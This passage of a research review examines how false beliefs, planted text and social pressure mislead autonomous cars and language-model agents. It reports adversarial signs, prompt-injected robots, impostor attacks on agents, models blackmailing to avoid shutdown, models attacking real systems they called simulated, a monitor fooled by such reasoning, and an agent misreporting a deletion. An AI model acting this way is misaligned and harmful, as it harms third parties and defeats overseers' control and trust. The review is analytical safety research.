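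Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated, because its effects can spread to planning and control, and fusion can amplify them. The experiments confirm that this can happen, but too few of them included planning and control to establish that it usually does.

Some errors that reach the planner cause harm only in certain situations. A car that fails to detect a stop sign may still stop if its map records the sign. If it doesn't stop, it breaks a traffic rule, but it hits somebody only if somebody is crossing.

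### Tests on commercial cars

Altered signs have provided the most direct comparison between laboratory results and cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition under real driving conditions, the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. It left open how many other cars such attacks would fool.

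Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS 2025 computer security conference. They tested four recent car models from leading brands against three published attacks that make a sign unrecognisable. They prepared each attack on publicly available vision models because manufacturers keep their own software secret. They tried 30 combinations of attack, vision model, car and type of sign, three times each.

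In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks were transferred from one vision model to another. The published rates also did not predict how the attacks would rank. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while attacks with published rates of 18.9% and 46.1% each succeeded in one. A low success rate in the laboratory therefore does not show that a particular car is safe.

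Part of the explanation may be how cars remember signs. In three of the four cars, the system kept a sign in memory after detecting it, even when the sign had been out of view for a minute, and cleared it only when the car passed the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose that an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five independent moments:

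- hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%
- creating a false sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Wang and colleagues took this kind of memory into account when they reassessed earlier attacks. Some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

Memory does not explain the differences between the cars, however. The one car that the attacks fooled did remember stop signs, while the other car that could recognise stop signs had no such memory and none of the attacks worked on it. Differences in the recognition software probably matter too. Memory protects against a hidden stop sign, but it can also keep a false sign, detected only for a moment by accident or through spoofing, in the car's world model until the car has driven past.

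Wang and colleagues ran these tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. They judged success by whether the dashboard displayed the sign, and did not measure whether the car would have braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they treat one tested model as representative of everything its brand sold. The cars were ordinary models with driver assistance, so the results cannot be applied directly to robotaxis.

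### Attacks on public roads

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on recorded data, in simulators or against vehicles under their control. Their published results include no case of anyone spoofing a car's perception on a public road to cause harm.

Such attacks may be rare because anyone who wants to endanger traffic has easier methods, such as removing a stop sign or putting a real obstacle in the road, which also work on human drivers. But a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. A phantom leaves nothing behind at the scene, and in the car's log it may look like an accidental false positive, so an investigator would need some separate reason to suspect an attack.

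## Language-model agents misled by text and staged situations

Agents built on language models take in much of their evidence as text, from emails, chat messages, web pages and signs in camera images. Deceptive text can corrupt an ethically important choice by giving the agent a false picture of its situation, an order, or an argument, whereas a false laser reading can only give a vehicle a false picture of its surroundings.

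Suppose an agent handles a doctor's email, and a stranger writes to ask for a patient's file. The agent may mistake the stranger for the doctor and send the file. This is a *false belief*, the same sort of error as a car detecting a phantom obstacle. Alternatively, the agent may know that he is a stranger but send the file because his message is worded as an order. This is *misplaced obedience*, in which the agent understands the situation but gives the text an authority that its writer does not have. Or the agent may know that the stranger has no right to the file but decide, after several angry messages, that his distress matters more than the patient's privacy. This is a *shifted judgement*, because the relevant facts have not changed.

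The patient's file leaks in every case, but the repairs differ. A better identity check would prevent the false belief and do nothing about an agent that obeys people it knows to be strangers. One way to find the cause is to correct the agent's belief and run the case again. If the agent now refuses, the false belief was probably responsible. (Saying that an agent believes something means only that its answers and actions fit with it being true. What it writes about its own reasoning is evidence of this, but not proof.)

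### Impostors and false emergencies

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and their own computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (anyone can download it), and two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and held authority over it.

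One researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, it noticed that the claimed identity did not match and refused again. In a new private conversation, Ash had no access to the earlier exchange or its own suspicions. It accepted the researcher as its owner without checking, deleted the files that stored its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. Ash ran on the same model with the same owner's instructions in both conversations but had different evidence about who was writing, so this is a clear case, for a single episode, of a false belief leading to harm.

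After the two weeks, another researcher impersonated the owner and told Ash about an emergency in which a named man was supposedly trying to harm the owner and many other people. The researcher told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its entire contact list. It also tried to publish the accusation on a social network for AI agents, but failed only because the network had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

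If the owner had sent that message and the threat had been real, warning people might have been right. Because both were false, the warning defamed someone instead of protecting people. But the false belief was only part of what went wrong. Genuine owners can also be mistaken, and a public accusation can ruin an innocent person. Even an assistant that fully trusted the message could have asked a question first, or alerted the people at risk instead of a whole mailing list.

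Agents can also go wrong by refusing to believe a warning. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and reporting that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate, which was the right result because the story was false. However, they had checked the story by asking the owner's chat account, one of the accounts reported stolen, and accepted its reassurance. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on the same check. If the warning had been true, they would have kept obeying the impostor.

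An agent can be wrong about what its own action will achieve even when no one deceives it. A woman other than Ash's owner had emailed it a secret in confidence and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, did so once she approved, and reported that the secret was gone. Ash had sacrificed its owner's use of the email account to protect a stranger's secret, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

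These episodes show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often they do. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

Safety researchers sometimes stage a situation to find out what an agent would do in it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reported experiments in which models managed the email of an invented company. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers had arranged the details so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the shutdown. In one version, they told the model to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment.

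Out of 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real in 107 and that it was a test in 324. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the first group and 6.5% of the second. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the model a belief, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

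The situation was staged, so the model was wrong in the runs where it called the situation real. That mistake does not excuse the blackmail, which would have been worse with a real victim. Ash's mass email, by contrast, might have been defensible if Ash's beliefs had been true. If the model's stated beliefs were sincere, its false belief exposed a bad choice that it tended to avoid when it suspected a test, rather than distorting a sound one.

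Some of the other scenarios involved confusion as well as bad choices. Models sent confidential documents to a supposed rival company without specific evidence that its email was genuine, which Anthropic compares to people falling for scams. In a more extreme and deliberately artificial scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert for an executive trapped in a server room. Anthropic excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when they had no reason to want him dead, because they might have misunderstood what the alert was for. Most of the remaining models cancelled it at least some of the time when the executive was about to replace them.

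Several newer models rarely take harmful actions in these scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* reran them in 2026 and found harmful actions in 0% to 1% of runs for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, while DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed in 94%. The low rates may reflect better conduct, or the models may now recognise the scenarios. Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its 2025 models, because the model often said it was being tested and probably suspected it even when it did not say so. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage in which the company explained this.

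Researchers at Anthropic say that any such test leaves open whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded anyway. In 2026, the company had to answer this question about four real incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

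The assessment tested whether correcting a model's belief changed its actions. Researchers restarted the recorded runs partway through and changed the evidence shown to the model. The results differed between models.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a false belief about permission was a large part of the cause. But Anthropic also calls the conduct reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

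Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw the same computer outputs but had not done the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The stated belief therefore seems to be more a product of the task than the cause of the attack. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

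An excuse of this kind can also mislead an overseer. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous conduct. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation. That statement was true, so they may act this way less often against a real target. This is hard to settle by testing, because a safe test of whether an agent will harm real people has to be a simulation.

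### Planted text that an agent obeys

Engineers have begun to use vision-language models to direct robots and drones, partly because they hope the models will handle unusual situations better. But these models can read signs, so someone could plant a sign to mislead them.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic vehicle in a university corridor. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. They placed a printed sign either on the blocking vehicle or off to the side and measured how often the model ordered the robotic vehicle to proceed.

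| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking vehicle | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's explanations show that it had noticed the obstacle. In one, it identified the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the paper sign to mean that moving was safe and gave the order to proceed.

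Planted signs had a similar effect in photographs of real streets. In one scene without a planted sign, a driving system that used GPT-4o decided to brake to avoid a possible collision with pedestrians or other vehicles. With the sign in view, it chose to turn left while pedestrians were crossing, and explained that the turn followed the traffic signal. According to Burbano and colleagues, the system still identified the pedestrians at an earlier step. A check that only compared its list of objects with the street would not have caught the error.

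Misplaced obedience can be hard to distinguish from a false belief, because a sign can contain information as well as an order. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The model's stated reason was that this roof had a clear indication of safety and the other had none, so it had apparently accepted a false claim. In a search task, misleading text on a civilian car led a model to identify it as the police car the drone was looking for, which is plainly a false belief.

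Across these tasks, the signs succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against InternVL2.5 on images the researchers had not used to prepare the signs. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading, so improving a model's perception can make this problem worse. But InternVL2.5 did not drive more safely. In the new street scenes, it gave the command the attackers wanted 33% of the time without a sign and 51% with one, so most of the wrong commands it gave with a sign present would probably have occurred without any attack.

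The figures for the robotic vehicle are based on commands given in response to photographs, not on collisions. The researchers had also selected the signs for their effect on these models. Two simpler signs failed, and the driving system correctly stopped for the pedestrians. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the InternVL2.5 model was small, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models would make the same mistake.

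An agent cannot avoid the problem by ignoring all writing, because a self-driving car, for example, has to obey detour signs that are not on its map. The car needs a way to judge who put the text there and whether they have authority over traffic. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the team plans to work on ways to authenticate written instructions and check that they fit the robot's mission and safety.

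Shapira and colleagues tested newer agents, with mixed results. One agent read instructions that a researcher had put in an image, identified them as an attack and refused to follow them, noting that putting them in a picture did not change its constraints. But a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write rules for the chat server, then later added harmful ones. Ash regarded the rules as its own and followed them. It removed several people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the rules with other agents without being asked. Resisting text that looks like an attack evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist text that looks legitimate.

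### Moral verdicts that change under pressure

An agent can have its facts right and obey only the people it should, yet still be talked out of a sound judgement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* They showed 23 open-weight vision-language models 2,566 images with accompanying text and asked whether the behaviour in each was morally wrong. They then altered the text, the image or the conversation in five ways and counted how often the verdict flipped. The average flip rate across all models and alterations was 40.3%.

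| Alteration | Type | Verdicts flipped | Adds invented background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | Text | 62.8% | No |
| Contradicting the model up to five times | Text | 59.1% | No |
| Describing a background to the scene | Text | 42.5% | Yes |
| Putting the same description in the image | Visual | 24.7% | Yes |
| Adding a tick or a cross to the image | Visual | 12.5% | No |

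The textual alterations flipped 54.8% of verdicts on average and the visual ones 18.6%. In the two rows with an invented background, the same description had a little over half as much effect inside the image as in the text. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models give more weight to text input than to visual input. They also point out that some older models resisted the visual changes only because they could barely detect them. InternVL2.5 seems to have been harder to mislead with signs for a similar reason.

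Liu and colleagues treat every reversed verdict as a failure because they assume the alterations leave the moral situation unchanged. That assumption is doubtful for the invented backgrounds. The researchers asked another model to write a time, place or cultural setting that would make wrong behaviour right or right behaviour wrong. If a picture shows one person cutting another with a blade, and the accompanying text places them in an operating theatre, the sensible verdict changes. A model that accepts the text and revises its verdict has responded correctly to what it now believes. It may have been too trusting, but that is an error in its beliefs rather than its morals.

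Some invented backgrounds would not justify a new verdict. Liu and colleagues give the example of officials who separate refugees from their children and leave the children without proper care. Adding that a refugee has stolen something does not make this acceptable. Many people would also deny that a cruel practice becomes right because a society once approved of it. The collection probably includes some backgrounds that justify a new verdict and some that don't, so the 42.5% and 24.7% combine reasonable and unreasonable revisions in unknown proportions.

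Leaving out the invented backgrounds does not lower the overall figure, since the other three alterations average about 45%. But the two with the largest effects have a different weakness as measures of moral judgement. When the researchers contradicted a model, they also told it which answer it must give, so a flip may be obedience to the user. When they wrote the start of its answer, that opening already stated a verdict, and the model may only have completed the text consistently. Both results are worrying in a system that makes decisions, since users do contradict agents and give them orders, but they do not establish that the model had come to see the behaviour differently. The tick or cross comes closest to changing only the pressure on the model, and it flipped one verdict in eight.

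Larger models were not reliably better at keeping their verdicts when contradicted. Among the Gemma 3 models, the 27-billion-parameter model changed its verdict about 90% of the time, compared with about 72% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Asking a model to review its answer against its ethical guidelines restored about 38% of the flipped verdicts, the best result of the three simple remedies that Liu and colleagues tried.

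*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. In one task, a model had to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. The researchers asked each question first without a cue, then with a short cue favouring one of the groups. A cue might say that the user would personally prefer to save the young, or that saving them would make the user happy. The numbers and ages of the people at risk stayed the same.

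The cues moved the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the original questions moved them by only 1.1 points, so chance explains little of the effect. In a set of everyday dilemmas, the shift was 12.3 points, compared with 2.5 for repetition. A third task, based on a test for social bias, showed a shift of 17.7 points, but the researchers had removed the option of answering "unknown". Forced guesses are easy to sway, so this shift need not reflect a change in moral judgement.

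When the models reasoned before answering, users' wishes and emotional appeals swayed them less, but examples in which the smaller group had been saved swayed them more. In the life-saving task, 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue, so a user who pressed for one group could make the model favour the other.

Blandfort and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 whether anything in the question had tried to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. This pattern came from GPT-5.2. Cues backfired much less often with DeepSeek, which usually admitted the effect. An investigator who asks an agent why it made a choice may therefore get a sincere-sounding explanation that contradicts the agent's pattern of choices.

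Pressure can also build over a conversation, as it did with Ash. The agent had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, a proportionate remedy, but he rejected that offer and each one that followed. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people uninvolved in the dispute. The original wrong was real, but nothing in the exchange showed it to be more serious than it had been at the start. Ash did refuse to erase its memory file completely, and it dropped its promise to leave as soon as its owner told it to stay.

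Training can make moral choices steadier, at least in small models. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) gave models 30 scenarios, including one in which a poor family cannot pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Choices were scored from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more ethical ones. Singh then instructed the models to adopt various roles. The roles worsened Gemma-2-27B's average score by 0.162, but by only 0.031 after training that rewarded the model for sound moral reasoning in a game of cooperation. Training with random rewards did not produce this improvement, so exposure to the role instructions alone was not enough.

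The training lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 66.5% on a separate test of moral judgement without any role instructions. It also did little to fix the model's weakness to role instructions. When Singh told the trained model to play a ruthless character from fiction, its score rose from 0.032 to 0.125, and in the medicine scenario it chose to serve the wealthy customer. That choice leaves the family without the medicine, even though it may reflect obedience to an instruction more than a change of values, as with the contradicted models.

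## How a false belief passes through an ethical trade-off

An agent with steady values can still make a harmful choice when its facts are wrong. This is hard to trace in most driving software, where the values are hidden in settings such as Uber's one-second delay. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner whose ethical trade-offs are written as formulas and whose code is public, so we can follow a false report through the calculation to the car's choice.

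### The planner's four steps

The planner repeats four steps about ten times a second:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user, including the people in the car.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. To reach the top level, a trajectory must be physically possible, among other requirements, and its risk must not exceed a set limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*.
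3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the car begins to follow it.

The limit can rule out a whole manoeuvre. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. When every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner still has to choose one, so it compares them on risk alone, ignoring the comfort and mobility (reaching the destination quickly) that it normally considers as well. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit, because they think society should debate how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

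Risk here means expected harm, with *p* as the probability of a collision and *H* as the harm it would cause:

R = p × H

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's movement as a bell-shaped spread of positions around the most likely path. The risk to a road user changes along a trajectory, so the planner uses the highest risk at any point on it.

Harm runs from 0 to 1. For a collision between road users A and B, the planner first calculates how much the impact would change A's speed:

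Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The lighter party undergoes the larger change. The planner then converts the change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from US crash records, so *H* is the probability of a serious injury or worse. They used one set of constants for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others without protection. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. They deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

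This model accounts for uncertainty only in how other road users will move. The planner takes the list of detected road users as given. The formula therefore does not account for the chance that a detected pedestrian does not exist, and it includes no *R* for a pedestrian the perception system misses. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) acknowledges that uncertainty about detection and localization remains an open point.

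The movement predictions have weaknesses too. Geisslinger notes that the bell-shaped spread includes places where a vehicle could not drive, which leaves too little probability on the road and makes collisions seem less likely than they are. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same network in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* and found that it often made physically impossible predictions, and that these were overconfident about the first moments ahead.

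### How the planner weighs risks

The risk part of the cost combines four principles. In the table, *n* is the number of road users.

| Principle | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | Favours a low average risk |
| Equality | J_E = average difference in R between two road users | Favours similar risks for everyone |
| Worst-off | J_M = (largest H)^γ | Favours a mild worst injury, however likely or unlikely |
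| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ | Reduces the weight of people who caused the danger |

Each *r* is a person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

This version comes from Geisslinger's dissertation. The 2022 paper prints J_B a second time in the last term, apparently by mistake, since its text describes responsibility. It also lacks the division by *n*, which turns out to be important. With the division, the first and last terms add up to:

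(w_B / n) × [(1 − r₁)R₁ + … + (1 − rₙ)Rₙ]

Under the total-risk principle, the risk to someone with a responsibility of 0.5 then counts at half weight, and everyone's risk keeps some weight. Without the division, and with four road users, this weight would be ¼ − ½ = −¼, so a trajectory would score better on those two terms the more it endangered that person.

Geisslinger combines the principles because each has unacceptable results on its own. Minimising total risk alone would mean choosing a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm (1.0) to one person over a 50% chance of harm of 0.6 to each of two people, because the total expected harm is 0.5 rather than 0.6. Equality alone would mean choosing certain, maximum harm to both people over a 10% chance of a slight injury to one of them.

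The 2022 paper leaves the weights open. For his dissertation, Geisslinger asked 247 people to choose between pairs of options, each of which stated the probability and severity of harm to two people. The participants gave the most weight to total risk and relatively little to equality, but they did not represent the public. Because the questions stated every probability, the answers don't show what a car should do when its probabilities are wrong.

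In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner, with equal weights, to a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner put its own car at about as much risk as the selfish one did, but put pedestrians and cyclists at significantly lower risk. The result was less clear in the few simulated accidents, where total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They also did not model detection errors, so the results show how the planner distributes risk when its list of road users is correct.

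### Facts that select the values

In this design, the perception system supplies the facts and people choose the weights. Several of those facts also determine whose interests count, and by how much, so the design does not fully separate facts from values.

The harm estimate depends on the kind of road user. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula above gives a change in her speed of about 9.5 metres per second. If the perception system has labelled her as another 1,500 kg car, the calculated change is only 5. The planner also switches to the constants for people inside vehicles, which give less harm for the same change in speed. Both effects make hitting her look less serious. The planner's extra protection for vulnerable people comes largely from this harm model, so a wrong label can remove it without any change to the ethical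 weights. Uber's software first labelled the pedestrian in Tempe as a vehicle, and a planner like this one would have estimated the harm to her as if she were in a car.

Apparent rule-breaking is another such fact. For each road user, the planner calculates the area that he or she could reach physically and legally. If a possible collision lies outside that area but is physically possible, the planner can hold that person responsible, which raises *r* and lowers the weight of the risk to them. Suppose a pedestrian crosses on a green signal, but the car's camera misreads it as red. If the planner gives her a responsibility of 0.5, the total-risk principle counts a risk of 0.04 to her as 0.02. (Geisslinger and colleagues have not settled the values of *r*.)

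An error about one road user can also reduce the weight the planner gives to another. Geisslinger describes a vehicle that reacts appropriately to a second vehicle outside the range of the automated car's sensors. The first vehicle may then seem irresponsible to the automated car. Some cases would remain unclear even if the planner knew everyone's position. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one running for his life, and that the planner has only limited information for judging responsibility.

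The maximum acceptable risk makes the values depend more abruptly on facts. A phantom object directly ahead may push every trajectory over the limit, so comfort and travel time stop counting. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, a dangerous trajectory stays valid, and its speed and smoothness count in its favour.

The equality term can increase a real person's risk to protect someone who does not exist. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.05 and a passenger a risk of 0.01, while another gives each of them 0.03. The total risk is the same, so the equality term favours the second trajectory. If the pedestrian does not exist, this choice triples the passenger's risk without protecting anyone.

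The principles still hold. Pedestrians do need more protection than people in cars, and a planner that ignored the difference would treat them worse. But a planner has to identify vulnerable people before it can give them extra protection.

### A phantom and a missed pedestrian

In a simpler, invented example, the weights stay fixed and only the reported probability is wrong. A car can drive on or brake hard. If there is a pedestrian ahead, driving on will cause her a harm of 0.8. Braking hard will spare her, but it has a 5% chance of causing a passenger a harm of 0.2, so its expected harm is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

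If *p* is now the probability that the pedestrian is there, the expected harm of driving on is 0.8 × p. Braking is better when:

0.8 × p > 0.01, which means p > 0.0125

The car should therefore brake if the chance of a pedestrian is greater than one in eighty. These values are quite protective, but they do not prevent either of the following mistakes.

| What is ahead | Reported probability | Expected harm of driving on | Expected harm of braking | Choice |
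|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a phantom) | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.01 | Brake |
| A pedestrian | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | Drive on |

The planner's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the first the passenger bears the risk of hard braking for no benefit, and in the second the car hits the pedestrian.

Giving the pedestrian's safety more weight could correct the second choice, but the car would then brake for almost every faint signal, including many splashes and plastic bags. The weight would have to rise more than 12.5-fold to make the car brake, because 0.0008 × 12.5 = 0.01. Since the new weight would apply to every signal, the car would brake hard whenever the reported chance of a pedestrian was one in a thousand.

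Correcting the first choice by the same method would be worse. The pedestrian's weight would have to fall to less than a seventieth of its original value, and the car would then drive on even when the perception system was 90% sure of a pedestrian who was really there. No single weight corrects both choices, since any weight high enough to make the car brake at a probability of 0.001 also makes it brake at 0.9. The planner receives only the probability, so it cannot distinguish a phantom reported at 0.9 from a real pedestrian reported at 0.9.

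A large factual error may not change the choice, while a small one can reverse it. If the perception system outputs a probability of 0.3 when the correct value is 0.9, the car still brakes. If it outputs 0.010 when the correct value is 0.015, the car drives on when it should have braked.

A single collision doesn't prove that the reported probability was wrong. If the system is calibrated, one in a thousand of the signals it reports at 0.001 comes from a pedestrian. Driving on is then the better policy by these values, although the car will occasionally hit someone. If pedestrians cause more than one in eighty of those signals, the reported probabilities need correcting and the car should have been braking for such signals. An investigator would need records of many similar signals to tell which is the case.

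The example also lets the car act on the probability that a pedestrian exists, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues' planner receives a list that either includes an object or doesn't. Suppose the detector's scores are calibrated and it drops everything below 0.2, the threshold of one of Autoware's camera-based detectors. The planner would then receive no detections with scores between 0.0125 and 0.2, even though the car should brake for all of them under the values in the example.

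### When only the worst harm counts

The worst-off principle responds differently to false reports because it does not use probability. In the braking example, the worst possible harm is 0.8 from driving on and 0.2 from braking, so a car that minimises the worst possible harm brakes. It brakes whether the reported chance of a pedestrian is 90% or one in a billion, so any phantom in its path can trigger braking, however improbable. The principle does not protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed entirely, because the comparison does not include harm to that pedestrian.

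This principle is only one of four in the planner, and the exponent γ reduces its effect, because harm is less than 1 and shrinks when raised to a higher power. We can add the worst-off cost to the expected harms in the braking example, with equal weight. If γ is 10, this adds 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 to driving on and a negligible amount to braking. The 0.107 is more than ten times the expected harm of braking, so the car still brakes for any phantom. If γ is 30, the added amount falls to about 0.0012, and the car brakes only when the probability exceeds about 0.011, close to the original threshold.

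Geisslinger chose γ empirically, to bring the worst-off cost into a similar range to the other costs. The value of γ can determine whether the car brakes for every improbable danger. The bell-shaped predictions add to this problem because they never fall quite to zero, so a collision with any detected road user always has some tiny probability. Unless the software disregards probabilities below some minimum, the worst-off cost could include the harm from practically impossible collisions.

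A rule can protect the worst-off without being so sensitive to phantom detections. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier proposal by the philosopher Leben, in which a car estimates each person's chance of survival and chooses the action that gives the person with the lowest chance the best prospects. A similar rule for the braking example would minimise the highest expected harm to any one person. It would compare 0.8 × p for the pedestrian with 0.01 for the passenger, so the car would brake when p is above 0.0125, as before. Geisslinger's rule is extremely sensitive to phantoms because it leaves out probability. This was deliberate, because multiplying probability by harm can make a small chance of death look the same as a large chance of a minor injury. That concern is reasonable, but ignoring probability altogether has a serious drawback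 when detections are unreliable.

### Objections to the planner

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner's ethics in a published comment. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in certain scenarios.

Geisslinger's dissertation defends combining principles, but does not directly answer the complaints about conflict and context. It presents the planner as an improvement on existing software, not as a complete or perfectly consistent ethical theory. This seems a fair response to the complaint about conflict, since a weighted sum is meant to settle conflicts between principles. The complaint about context is harder to dismiss. The worst-off principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society. He imagined people choosing those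 institutions without knowing what position they would have, or how likely each position was. A car does have estimates of how likely a collision is, so ignoring them requires a further justification.

The conflict also makes the choice sensitive to factual errors. In the braking example, if the reported probability is 0.001, minimising total risk favours driving on and the worst-off principle favours braking, so the choice depends on their weights. At 0.02, both favour braking. An error in the reported probability can therefore create or remove a conflict between the planner's moral principles.

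Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the automated car's perspective. A car that overtakes someone and cuts in from their blind spot may predict both vehicles' paths exactly and still take the other driver by surprise. They are right that the planner does not consider how uncertain other people are about what the car will do. They also say that it ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, but this seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives separate results for the two sides.

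To test whether this matters, the researchers simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at a T-junction, with three versions of a new planner. The "egoistic" version minimised risk from the car's perspective, the "altruistic" version from the other road users' perspectives, and the "collective" version minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version lowered the estimated risk for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put the car at considerable risk. These figures are based on the researchers' own risk estimates, not crash counts, and the simulated road users did not react to the car.

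The collective planner may well distribute risk more fairly by considering other people's perspectives, but it depends on an additional belief, which can be wrong, about how well those people can predict the car. In one merging scenario, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty to low, and the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles. When they set it to moderate or high, the car slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back. They had to set these levels by hand because models that could estimate them are still at an early stage. On a real road, a car that mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one might take the narrow gap in front of someone who was not expecting it.

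### Choice rules that people can exploit

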